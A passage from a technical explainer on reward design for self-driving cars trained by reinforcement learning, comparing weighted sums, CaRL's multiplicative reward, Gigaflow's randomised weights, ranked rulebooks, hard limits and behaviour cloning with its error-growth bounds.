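| Snow, level, near a blind bend | 15 m | 21 km/h |
| Snow, level, with a clear view | 60 m | 49 km/h |

The flat penalty would let the car approach the blind bend too fast and make it drive too slowly on the road with a clear view. It would also not account for ice on a clear night. The table also leaves out traffic behind the car. A driver close behind may not be able to stop if the car slows suddenly, so the car may need to slow down earlier and more gradually.

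Separate reward corrections for each combination of driving conditions would soon become unmanageable. Even with only three levels each, snow, visibility, slope, tyres and following traffic produce 243 combinations.

The law relies on human drivers' judgment instead of listing a speed for every condition. Section 22350 of California's Vehicle Code forbids driving at a speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent having due regard for weather, visibility", the traffic, and the surface and width of the road. A court may later disagree with the driver about what was reasonable, but the designer of a reward function has to decide what is reasonable before training starts.

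German traffic law requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, a rule that is closer to a formula. A reward term based on this rule could replace most of the separate corrections with one calculation, much as the virtual lead vehicle replaced the fixed braking distances. But the calculation would still need a good estimate of friction, and it would not account for the vehicle behind.

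### Could the car learn to slow down without a snow term?

The designer may not need a snow term. If the simulator models friction and the reward penalises crashes, a car that drives at 50 km/h on snow will crash more often than one that slows down, so training will favour slowing down. Training could also teach the car to adjust its speed for slopes, blind bends and vehicles behind, without anyone specifying the right speed for each case.

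The best argument against adding a term for every condition is that cars can learn some safe behavior from the danger of doing otherwise. The Tartu cars learned to turn from the correct lane partly because turning from the wrong one was dangerous. Cars could learn caution in snow the same way, but only if the training meets several conditions.

The simulator has to include slippery roads. CARLA can model wheel friction, according to Delavari and colleagues, but the designer also has to vary it during training. The car must meet enough sudden obstacles on snow to learn that its usual speed is dangerous there. The simulated drivers around it should respond to the snow too, or the car may learn to slow down among drivers who behave as if the road were dry.

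The policy also has to detect when the road is slippery. Saleem and Kim's policy receives 99 numbers describing the car's speed and controls, the route, the traffic light and nearby obstacles. None of them measures grip or the weather. A policy with these inputs would have to drive at about the same speed on dry and snowy roads, which would be too slow on one or too fast on the other. A policy with memory might infer the grip from how the car responds to its brakes.

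Other reward terms must not cancel the lesson. Abouelazm and colleagues found that papers with a target speed often fix it at the speed limit, whatever the weather or traffic. Saleem and Kim calculate theirs from the curve of the road and the stage of training. The main part of their speed term is

1 − |speed − target speed| / target speed

If the target speed is 50 km/h, a car that slows to 31 km/h for snow would receive 0.62 from the speed term at each step instead of 1. The crash penalty would have to outweigh both this loss and the loss from arriving later. With such a reward, the designer would need to correct or remove the speed term before the car could learn to slow down for snow.

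### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually set the weights by training a car, watching it drive and changing whatever seems wrong. Knox and colleagues heard from eight of the teams whose papers they reviewed. All eight had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

The reward may overfit, meaning that it works well in the conditions where the designer tested it but not in others. Those conditions include the roads, the weather, the learning method and the length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the cars they used to tune the reward. A car may find a loophole in a long run that it would not find in a short one.

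Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers also tested thousands of rewards in a simple game, in which a character on a small grid has to find food but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of steps on which the character is not hungry. When the researchers changed the discount factor, the size of the learning steps or the learning method, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

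They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward and a learning method for the game. 68% of the experts chose a reward that was overfitted to their learning method or its settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward under which the best policy did not do the task properly. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, but the learning program adds up the rewards over time. This can lead to the same problem seen in the circling bicycle.

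The game is far simpler than driving, so the percentages do not show how often driving rewards fail. But the game's rewards had only four numbers to set. For a driving reward with 12 weights, testing every combination of five values per weight would take about 244 million training runs, so designers can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may use it to tune shaping hints if the hints are separate from the true reward. The designer may also change the true reward after watching a car, if its behaviour shows that the designer overlooked something people want. Changing the true reward only because one learning method struggles with it is harder to justify.

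Reward design has limits even when it is automated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and these rounds mainly adjusted the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that optimising the weights alone often brings limited gains, since a policy may still favour whichever terms produce the largest numbers.

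### Weights that change with the situation

Some researchers let the weights change during the drive instead of looking for one set that suits every road. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, did this for a conventional path planner whose reward has 15 terms, including acceleration, distance from the lane centre and closeness to obstacles. Keeping to the centre should matter more on a straight road than on a bend, where some deviation is reasonable. A neural network therefore uses the paths the planner has just evaluated to predict all 15 weights for the next round of planning.

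The researchers trained the network on human driving in Hamburg so that the planner would favour paths close to the ones people took. During training, the average distance from the human path fell by 78% with the network and by 60% with one fixed set of weights. But the distance with the network was high at the start, which left more room for improvement.

On separate test stretches, they compared the network with two other methods. One sorted the human drives into groups and gave each group its own weights. The other used weights fitted in advance to the type of situation being tested. The table compares the network's average distance from the human path with that of the other two methods.

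| Test situation | Compared with grouped weights | Compared with weights for that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% lower | Similar |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% lower | Similar |
| Stopping and starting at lights | Similar | 13% lower |
| Following a lane | Higher | Higher |

The network therefore did about as well as weights chosen by someone who knew the situation in advance, except on the simplest stretch, where its changing weights were a disadvantage. These figures measure closeness to human driving and do not show that the car was safer. The simulation also returned the car to the human's position after each round of planning, so its errors could not build up.

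Other researchers apply the same idea to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts its weights to suit speed, road curvature and friction, so it could respond to snow if it had a good estimate of grip. But its weights affect how closely the car follows a planned path, and somebody still has to decide how fast the car should travel along it. Letting a network set the weights freely can also be dangerous, so *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024) restricts the network to a catalogue of weight sets that the researchers have already optimised.

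Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, trained networks to adjust a controller's weights in two racing simulators. Their method needed up to 70.6% less practice to match the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods learned to adjust the weights, so the comparison does not show how much better adjustable weights are than fixed ones.

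Saleem and Kim change the weights during training instead of during the drive. Their reward first emphasises progress, then gives more importance to safety, smoothness and traffic rules as the routes become longer and the requirements stricter. The trained car reached its destination on all 20 test drives, compared with 55% when they removed both the changing weights and the increasing difficulty. This is good evidence that the order of training matters, but training still ends with one set of weights, and the car has no separate set for snow.

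A network that chooses weights also needs a way to learn which choices are good. Zarrouki and colleagues score the resulting driving with a separate formula, whose terms the designer must again choose and balance. Rosbach and colleagues use human driving as the standard instead, so the result depends on the situations their drivers recorded.

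## Other ways to combine the terms: multiplying, ending the drive, ranking

However carefully a designer sets the weights, a weighted sum still lets large enough gains in other terms make up for any violation. Some researchers therefore multiply the terms, end the drive after a serious violation, or rank the terms so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one.

### Multiplying progress by penalties

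After finding that cars trained with Roach's reward waited at green lights, Jaeger and colleagues designed a replacement. They called the program they trained with it CaRL. At each step, the car receives

r = (percentage of the route just completed) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … − T

Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 as long as the car obeys the corresponding rule. T is a deduction at the end of the drive, equal to 1 point if the drive ended in a collision or with the car running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

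The factors for driving in CARLA are:

| What the car does | Factor |
|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in the opposite lane | 0 |
| Exceeds the speed limit | falls from 1 to 0 as the excess rises to 8 km/h |
| Moves away from the lane centre, except at junctions | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Would hit something within a second if nobody changed speed | 0.5 |
| Accelerates, brakes or turns harshly | between 1 and 0.5, depending on how many of six limits it exceeds |

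On a 1 km route, ten metres of good driving earn one point. A car that exceeds the speed limit by 4 km/h earns half a point for the same ten metres. It cannot make up the loss by driving further in the same time, because each metre of the route earns points only once. The last two factors continue to apply for 50 seconds, so a near miss at 30 km/h halves the reward for about the next 400 metres.

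Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, entering a junction on a red light, passing a stop sign without stopping completely, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds.

Progress along the route adds up to 100% and no factor exceeds 1, so a drive cannot earn more than 100 points. Only a car that completes the route without a violation earns all 100. Jaeger and colleagues wanted this limit because it rules out loopholes in which a car collects small rewards indefinitely. A car standing at a green light earns nothing because it makes no progress.

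Although they describe the result as a single reward for completing the route, it still includes the traffic rules as five factors and six reasons to end the drive, and someone had to define each one. They added the lane-centre factor because without it the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes. Because CARLA has no data on what people find comfortable in its simulated cars, they also had to guess the comfort limits, and they set them loosely.

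Multiplication makes the numbers easier to interpret. A factor of 0.5 halves the value of progress, and the designer can judge that without comparing it to every other term. But a factor of zero makes the other factors irrelevant. A car that earns no reward while in the opposite lane loses nothing more by speeding there.

The formula also handles some exceptions well. Suppose a van has stopped for good in the car's lane, and the car needs to use 30 metres of the opposite lane to get past. On a 1 km route, the car loses 3 points by going round. If it stays behind the van, the drive ends after 90 seconds and the car loses all the points for the rest of the route. The car should therefore go round, even though nobody wrote a rule about stopped vans.

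### What ending the drive deters

Ending the drive when a car runs a red light removes the incentive to run it however long the wait, which a fixed penalty could not do. In the earlier invented example, a 5-point penalty worked only for waits of up to 50 seconds. Under CaRL's reward, a car that enters the junction on red collects nothing on the other side, so it gains nothing by leaving early. Even at a broken light, the car does better to stay, because the 90-second limit ends the drive without a deduction, while crossing would lose it a point.

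However, the deterrent weakens along the route. If a car would otherwise finish perfectly, it loses 91 points by crashing one tenth of the way along, 90 that it had yet to earn and 1 for T. If it crashes with 2% of the route left, it loses 3 points. The incentive to take risks usually shrinks too, because hurrying only brings forward the few points that remain. But once the car has collected them all, it has almost no incentive to avoid a crash.

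Jaeger and colleagues ran into this problem on nuPlan, where each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Their cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this with a survival bonus. They scaled the original reward down to a maximum of 40 points and added 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps the car survived, for up to 60 more. A car that crashes with three seconds left then loses about 12 points, even if it has already finished its route.

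The original CaRL reward also fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to older reward functions. A car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a car that stays parked earns 0, so driving scores higher than staying parked even when a crash is certain. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small because a large deduction would punish a car for setting off before it had learned to drive. Adding the survival bonus happens to correct the order. On nuPlan, a parked car then earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway through the route and the simulation earns just under 50.

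### CaRL's results

The best evidence for the new reward comes from the experiment in which larger batches ruined Roach's driving. A larger batch averages more recorded steps for each adjustment. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with each reward at each batch size. The table gives the driving score in CARLA, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
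| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed hints helped when batches were small, but CaRL improved by 17 points with larger batches and overtook Roach. The best CaRL result is only 4 points above the best Roach result, and the Roach runs varied by about 7 points, so the new reward did not produce a clearly better driver from the same amount of training.

Large batches let many simulators run at once, which made it practical to train for 300 million steps instead of 10 million. With batches of 16,384 and the longer training, CaRL scored 64, compared with 31 for a slightly modified version trained for 10 million steps. The longer training took a week on eight graphics processors.

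| Program | How it works | Driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Handwritten rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach, original training settings | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

All five programs received exact information about the surrounding traffic instead of camera images. PDM-Lite also received the type and settings of upcoming dangerous situations, which no real car could get, and it had special rules for some of them. CaRL's lead over PlanT is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the two are best treated as equal. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average. Its main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind when another car ran a red light, which CARLA counts against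 it.

On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. A rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues then trained another version for twice as long, with a reward that added up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. This version beat the rule-based planner, scoring 93.9 and 93.1.

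In preliminary tests in CARLA, the version that added the terms did worse, because a car that never moves gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. On nuPlan, each simulation starts with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver, so it cannot avoid driving and soon learns that driving earns more reward. Adding the terms can therefore work when the starting conditions keep the car from learning to stand still, but Jaeger and colleagues recommend it only for getting the highest possible nuPlan score.

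### Gigaflow: training with many sets of weights

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the weighted sum in Gigaflow, the system that the Tartu researchers tried to follow on a smaller scale, but did not settle on one set of weights. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws new weights for every road user. The reward has ten terms:

| Term | Range of the weight or setting |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1, within a radius of 2 to 12 metres |
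| Collision | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration, or abrupt changes in it | −(0 to 0.1) for each limit exceeded |
| Pointing along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Keeping to the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075, with a preferred position up to half a metre to either side |
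| Reversing | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) |
| Moving forward at a reasonable speed | 0.0025, fixed |
| Time spent in motion | −0.000025, fixed |

As in the Tartu study, the policy receives its own car's weights as extra inputs, so the same network can drive one car aggressively and another carefully. It doesn't receive the other cars' weights, so it has to handle cars whose behavior it cannot predict, including a few that may drive against the traffic.

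With Gigaflow, the designer can also choose the weights after training, by trying different settings on the finished policy and keeping the ones that produce the best driving. With an ordinary reward, the designer would have to train a new policy to test each set. Gigaflow's approach takes much less computation, but the designer still has to tune the weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* makes a similar point about the ranges the weights are drawn from, which somebody also has to choose.

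To see which settings mattered most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the finished policy with 200 random sets of weights in nuPlan scenarios and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the radius that counts as reaching a waypoint and the weight on keeping to the lane centre. The collision weight was not among the top six, but it may still matter, because a car can take the same path with a smaller or larger margin for error. The result suggests that small terms, which look like matters of style, can determine which path a car takes.

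A test on a smaller policy of the same type supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, removing the comfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive, but dividing the collision weight by ten raised the collision rate only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Because a crash ends the drive, several other terms also reward the car for avoiding one.

### Gigaflow's results

The 1.6 billion km of training amounted to about 9,500 years of driving and took under ten days on eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world. Gigaflow then beat the best earlier programs on three benchmarks without having trained on any of them:

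- On three sets of CARLA routes, it scored 93, 99 and 92, against 90, 94 and 83 for handwritten programs with exact information about the traffic.
- On nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8 against 92.2.
- On Waymax, it scored 99.2% against at most 94.3%.

The CARLA scores can't be compared with CaRL's 64, because CaRL drove on a harder version of the routes, where other vehicles travel two to three times as fast. The Waymax result may make Gigaflow look slightly better than it is. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Waymax's route information was not public, so Gigaflow's goals came from the human driver's recorded path, which can reveal the driver's choice of lane.

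The two programs are easier to compare on nuPlan, where the version of CaRL with the added reward scored 93.1 in reactive traffic after a billion steps of practice and Gigaflow scored 93.8 after a trillion. Gigaflow's score is more impressive because CaRL trained on nuPlan's own recordings. But Gigaflow needed a thousand times as much practice, and Jaeger and colleagues suspect this is partly because it learned to drive under so many different weights. The two used similar amounts of computing power because Gigaflow's simulator is far faster.

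Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that the cars drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, without colliding or leaving the road. They chose favourable conditions for this test. They set the weights on collisions, leaving the road and red lights to their maximum for every car, removed the random disturbances used in training, and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others. All 50 cars in each simulation used the same careful policy. The result shows that the policy makes very few mistakes among copies of itself, but it does not count red-light violations and gives little indication of how often the policy would crash among people.

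### Is Gigaflow's reward "minimalistic"?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic" and say that they did not design delicate terms. This is hard to accept given that the reward has ten terms, twice as many as the 2017 CARLA reward. Several of them are also reward-shaping hints. For example, the researchers included the term for moving forward partly because it sped up early training.

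The word fits better in other respects. None of the terms refers to a particular situation, yet the cars learned to merge, negotiate roundabouts and make multi-point turns. Unlike Roach's terms, none relies on a handwritten planner to calculate a desired speed or position. The designers also did not need precise weights, since the policy learned to drive under a wide range of them.

But the simulator was set up to teach some of what a reward normally does, which can make the reward shorter. Besides keeping red lights short, it occasionally made up to 5% of the cars blind to other vehicles and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so the rest learned to leave a margin for other drivers' errors.

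### A simple and a complex reward, compared

The experiment in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* shows more directly what additional terms achieve. The researchers trained the same network with two rewards, for 100 billion steps each. The simple reward had three terms, for the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward added most of Gigaflow's other terms, all with fixed weights.

Cars trained with the simple reward adapted better to unfamiliar traffic, but their collision rate there was still about ten times as high as among copies of themselves, and more training did not steadily lower that rate. The gap was larger with the complex reward, possibly because the extra terms made all the cars drive in a similar, orderly way, which gave each car less practice with surprises.

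However, the weight on collisions also differed, at 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of terms.

The simple reward did much worse on driving quality. On nuPlan, the car trained with it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while a rule-based planner scored 95. Its overall score was 67, compared with the planner's 92. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, it scored only 61 for driving in the right direction.

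A richer reward also seems to produce more humanlike driving. On a scale where recorded human driving scores 0.80 and random driving scores 0.41, the simple reward reached 0.64 and policies with the fuller list of terms reached 0.68 to 0.70. Those policies also trained with random weights and had different controls, so the extra terms may not account for the whole improvement. A model that learned by copying people scored 0.74.

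Neither reward included traffic lights or stop signs, which the simulator does not have. The comparison concerns comfort, lanes and collisions, so it cannot show whether a short reward would be enough to make a car obey the law.

### Ranking the rules

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, in which the designer ranks rules by importance instead of giving them weights. Each rule has a score for how badly a possible path breaks it. One path is better than another if it does better on some rule that ranks above every rule on which it does worse. No gain on a lower rule, however large, can make up for a loss on a higher one.

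Suppose the rules for a car are, in order:

1. Do not hit anything.
2. Stay at least a metre away from vehicles and people.
3. Do not cross a solid line.
4. Make progress.
5. Drive comfortably.

A van has stopped in the lane, next to a solid line, and will stay for ten minutes. The opposite lane is clear. The car has three options, none of which involves a collision:

| Option | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Delay |
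|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | none | none | 10 minutes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | half a metre | none | 5 seconds |
| Cross the line | none | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |

The second rule eliminates squeezing past, and the third eliminates crossing the line. The car therefore waits for ten minutes, and it would also wait for ten hours. Under a weighted sum that subtracted 0.1 points for each second of delay and 20 points for crossing the line, the car would cross if the expected delay exceeded about 200 seconds.

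Most people would want the car to go round the van. The designer could rank progress above the solid line, but then the car would also cross solid lines to pass a slow cyclist and save one second. A better solution is to add a rule against standing behind a stationary obstacle for more than 30 seconds and rank it between the second and the third. The car would then pass the van but stay behind the cyclist.

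The designer has now written a sixth rule and decided where it belongs in the ranking. A rulebook still requires this work, and its list of rules can grow just as a list of reward terms can. The new rule would also need exceptions. For example, the car should not overtake a queue of cars at a level crossing.

Ranking makes the decisions easier to inspect. A lawyer or a member of the public can argue about whether a solid line should matter more than a ten-minute delay much more easily than about whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4. The designer can also add a comfort rule at the bottom of the list without changing anything above it, whereas a new term in a weighted sum can offset an existing penalty.

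### A car that never sets off

A strict ranking has a serious flaw when outcomes are uncertain, as they always are in traffic. Driving carries a higher risk of collision than staying parked. If avoiding collisions ranks strictly above progress, the car never sets off, even if the difference in risk is one in a billion. Knox and colleagues found the opposite mistake in most of the older rewards.

Learning makes the problem worse because a policy relies on imperfect estimates of what will happen. A meaningless difference between two safety estimates could decide what the car does. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a car with strictly ranked reward terms might give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still.

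Their solution is a tolerance. If two actions are nearly equal on a higher objective, the method treats them as tied and compares them on the next objective. In the following invented example, each number is how far an action falls short of the best available result, so lower is better.

| Action | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Slow down | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Keep going at the same speed | 0.60 | 0.00 |

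Under a strict ranking, the car stops, because stopping is the safest action by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.2, stopping and slowing down count as equally safe, while keeping the same speed is clearly less safe and is ruled out. The car then compares the remaining two actions on progress and slows down.

The tolerance removes part of ranking's appeal, because the car can now accept a small loss of safety in return for progress. Somebody also has to choose a tolerance for each objective. Because the method rescales its estimates before comparing them, a tolerance of 0.2 does not correspond to any fixed number of collisions or metres.

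The designer can also relax the ranking by using a partial order, which leaves some rules unranked relative to each other. This helps where people disagree or have no clear view. If the rulebook above did not rank the solid line against progress, neither waiting for the van nor crossing the line would be better than the other, and the car would need another way to choose. Abouelazm and colleagues let the car pick at random among the remaining actions.

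### Learning with ranked objectives

Earlier researchers had used rulebooks to design rewards, including one that let a car make controlled exceptions to traffic rules, but they still converted the ranking into a single number for training. Abouelazm and colleagues, a team that includes the three people who wrote the 2024 review of reward functions, kept the objectives separate. They ranked safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

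Their network makes a separate prediction for each objective. For every action, it predicts a range of possible returns, from bad luck to good luck, instead of only the average. The method then compares actions in three steps:

1. For each objective, it takes the best return that any action offers at each level of luck. Together these form an ideal result.
2. It measures how far each action falls short of the ideal on average. Differences within the tolerance count as ties.
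3. It works down the ranking and drops actions that are clearly worse than another. A lower objective can only decide between actions that the higher ones left tied.

The ranking also affects training. For example, when the network estimates how much progress the car could make from its next position, it uses only the actions that remain after the comparisons on safety, risk, lane keeping and progress itself. It therefore does not learn to predict progress that would require dangerous driving.

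The researchers tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights and compared it with an ordinary policy trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. They trained the cars at several junctions and tested them at three others, with three training runs for each method.

| Traffic | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
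| Half of maximum | 74% | 82% | 25% | 18% |
| Three quarters | 51% | 68% | 47% | 31% |
| Maximum | 43% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

The ranked policy did better at every level of traffic, and its advantage grew as the junctions became busier. A larger weighted-sum policy, with as many outputs as the ranked one, succeeded in only 50% of tests in the heaviest traffic, so the improvement does not simply come from a bigger network. Predicting the objectives separately was not enough either, since a policy that did this but then averaged the predictions succeeded in 39% of the busiest tests.

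The size of the tolerance mattered as much as the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ranked policy succeeded in 46% of the busiest tests, hardly more than the weighted sum. The designer has to choose a few tolerances instead of a list of weights, and choosing them badly can cancel the benefit. The researchers did not report results for a tolerance of zero, so the experiment does not show how often a strict ranking would have left the car standing still.

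Using the ranking during training as well as for choosing actions raised the success rate in the two busier settings by about 3 percentage points and kept cars on the road more often, but collisions became slightly more frequent at all three levels of traffic. A partial order, which leaves risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other, did about as well as the full ranking, with a 64% success rate in the heaviest traffic. The partial order reached only 50% when the ranking wasn't used in training.

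Even the best policy crashed in about a third of the busiest tests, far too often for a real car. The tests also can't show whether ranking makes a car obey the law, because the junctions had no traffic lights and the ranking had no rule about them. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest adding traffic lights as an objective in later work.

### Hard limits

A designer can also treat a rule as a limit and let the car pursue everything else within it. In training, the limit usually applies to an average. For example, the designer might look for the policy with the highest return among those that run, on average, at most one red light per 10,000 km. A common method penalizes violations, raising the penalty while the car exceeds the limit and lowering it when the car is well below. The designer then only has to decide how many violations are acceptable, which is easier than choosing the penalty. However,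 a limit on the average does not prevent any particular violation.

A conventional planner can instead apply the limit to each path by rejecting any that breaks a rule, but it needs a fallback for when it rejects them all. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* combines such a planner with the policy trained on the simple reward. The planner generates 15 paths and rejects those that would lead to a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The car normally follows the best remaining path. If none remains, the policy suggests several actions, and the program chooses the one that scores best over the next second.

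| Program | Difficult scenarios | Ordinary nuPlan scenarios | Comfort on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 24 | 92.1 | 95 |
| Policy alone | 45 | 67.2 | 39 |
| Both together | 57 | 92.5 | 92 |

The planner cannot change lanes, so in the difficult scenarios it often ran out of acceptable paths and scored poorly on its own. The policy could find a way through but drove roughly. Together they did better than either alone, and the policy's reward could stay short because the planner handled comfort and lanes most of the time. The planner still needed handwritten rules to score its paths and choose among them.

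## Copying human drivers and why small errors grow

A good driver slows down in snow, waits at red lights and crosses a solid line to get round a stopped van. Drivers balance the law, speed, comfort and the weather without giving each a numerical value. If a program could copy their driving, nobody would have to choose reward terms, weights or rankings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation is popular partly because, in many tasks, people find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to write a reward that produces it. Copying also avoids the crashes of trial and error, because the program learns from recordings.

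### What behaviour cloning minimises

Behaviour cloning starts from many recorded pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the human took in it. Training looks for the policy π that minimises the average error over all N pairs:

[L(π(s₁), a₁) + L(π(s₂), a₂) + … + L(π(s_N), a_N)] / N

The loss L measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. If L is the squared difference in steering angle, and the human steered 3 degrees left where the policy would steer 1 degree left, the loss for that pair is 4.

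The formula's main attraction is that it has no terms for lanes, lights or pedestrians. But it also treats errors of the same size alike, so a one-degree steering error counts as much on an empty road as beside a cyclist.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a small steering error leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right of its lane. At 50 km/h it drifts about 12 cm a second, so after four seconds it is half a metre off course. The human driver would have corrected the drift after a few centimetres, so the recordings contain hardly any views of the road from this position. The policy now has to predict what the human would do in a place the human rarely occupied. Its prediction is likely to be worse, which may take the car even further from the positions in the recordings.

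Here the policy itself causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets.

Researchers saw the problem early. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road images but already planned to train it on a person's driving. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. Better drivers make fewer such mistakes, so recordings of their driving contain fewer examples of recovery.

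Pomerleau's solution, which he describes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, was to generate the missing training examples with software. For each camera image, the software produced 14 more that showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to either side or turned by up to 6 degrees. Pomerleau adjusted the steering direction for each new image so that it led back to the point the person had been heading for. With these images, the network learned to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving, and it could then drive at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

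### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the growth of errors can get. Suppose that, in the situations the human met, the policy chooses a wrong action on an average share ε of the steps. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 points. If J stands for the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

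One factor of T comes from the number of steps on which the policy can make its first mistake. The other comes from the number of steps that this mistake can spoil, since it may put the car in a situation the training data don't cover.

Take a one-minute drive of 600 steps and an error rate of 0.001. The policy then makes 0.6 mistakes per drive on average, as long as it stays in situations like the human's. What those mistakes cost depends on how long their effects last:

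| What happens after a mistake | Extra cost, at most |
|---|---|
| It affects only its own step (Tε) | 0.6 |
| The car could be back on course within 20 steps (20Tε) | 12 |
| The car never recovers, and the risk is equal at every step | about 149 |
| The car never recovers, and all the risk is at the first step (T²ε) | 360 |

In the last case, the policy has a 60% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards, which still averages 0.001 per step. A 60% chance of losing all 600 steps gives an expected loss of 360 steps.

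The two smaller figures hold only if the error rate stays at 0.001 in the situations the policy itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

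All of these are worst cases, not forecasts. T²ε allows for a car that does everything wrong after one slip, whereas a real car five centimetres off course has nearly the same view of the road and will usually steer sensibly. At this error rate, the bound is also uninformative for drives of more than 1,000 steps, because it allows more mistakes than there are steps.

### What newer theory changes

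Foster and colleagues found that the square comes partly from how researchers measured the error. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. Many programs instead train with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the human's action. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the sum of these losses measures how well the policy predicts the entire drive. Under the older analysis, the program may need 100 times as many recorded drives to keep the total penalty the same when drives become ten times as long. Foster and colleagues prove that ten times as many are enough, and that the number need not grow at all if the maximum penalty for a drive stays fixed.

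The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and applies the same rule at every step. The tenfold figure also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. For experts who vary, as human drivers do, Foster and colleagues show that the square can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Steering is also hard to copy because a steering angle can take any value, so a copied angle is never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. A one-millimetre error that grows by 1% per step reaches 39 cm after 600 steps, and at 2% per step it reaches about 145 metres.

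Their result holds even for systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from its data which of two possible systems is real. The expert's corrections steady one system but destabilize the other, so a policy that copies them smoothly can turn a small error into a large one. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings of the expert and produces a smooth policy with no randomness or only simple random noise. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

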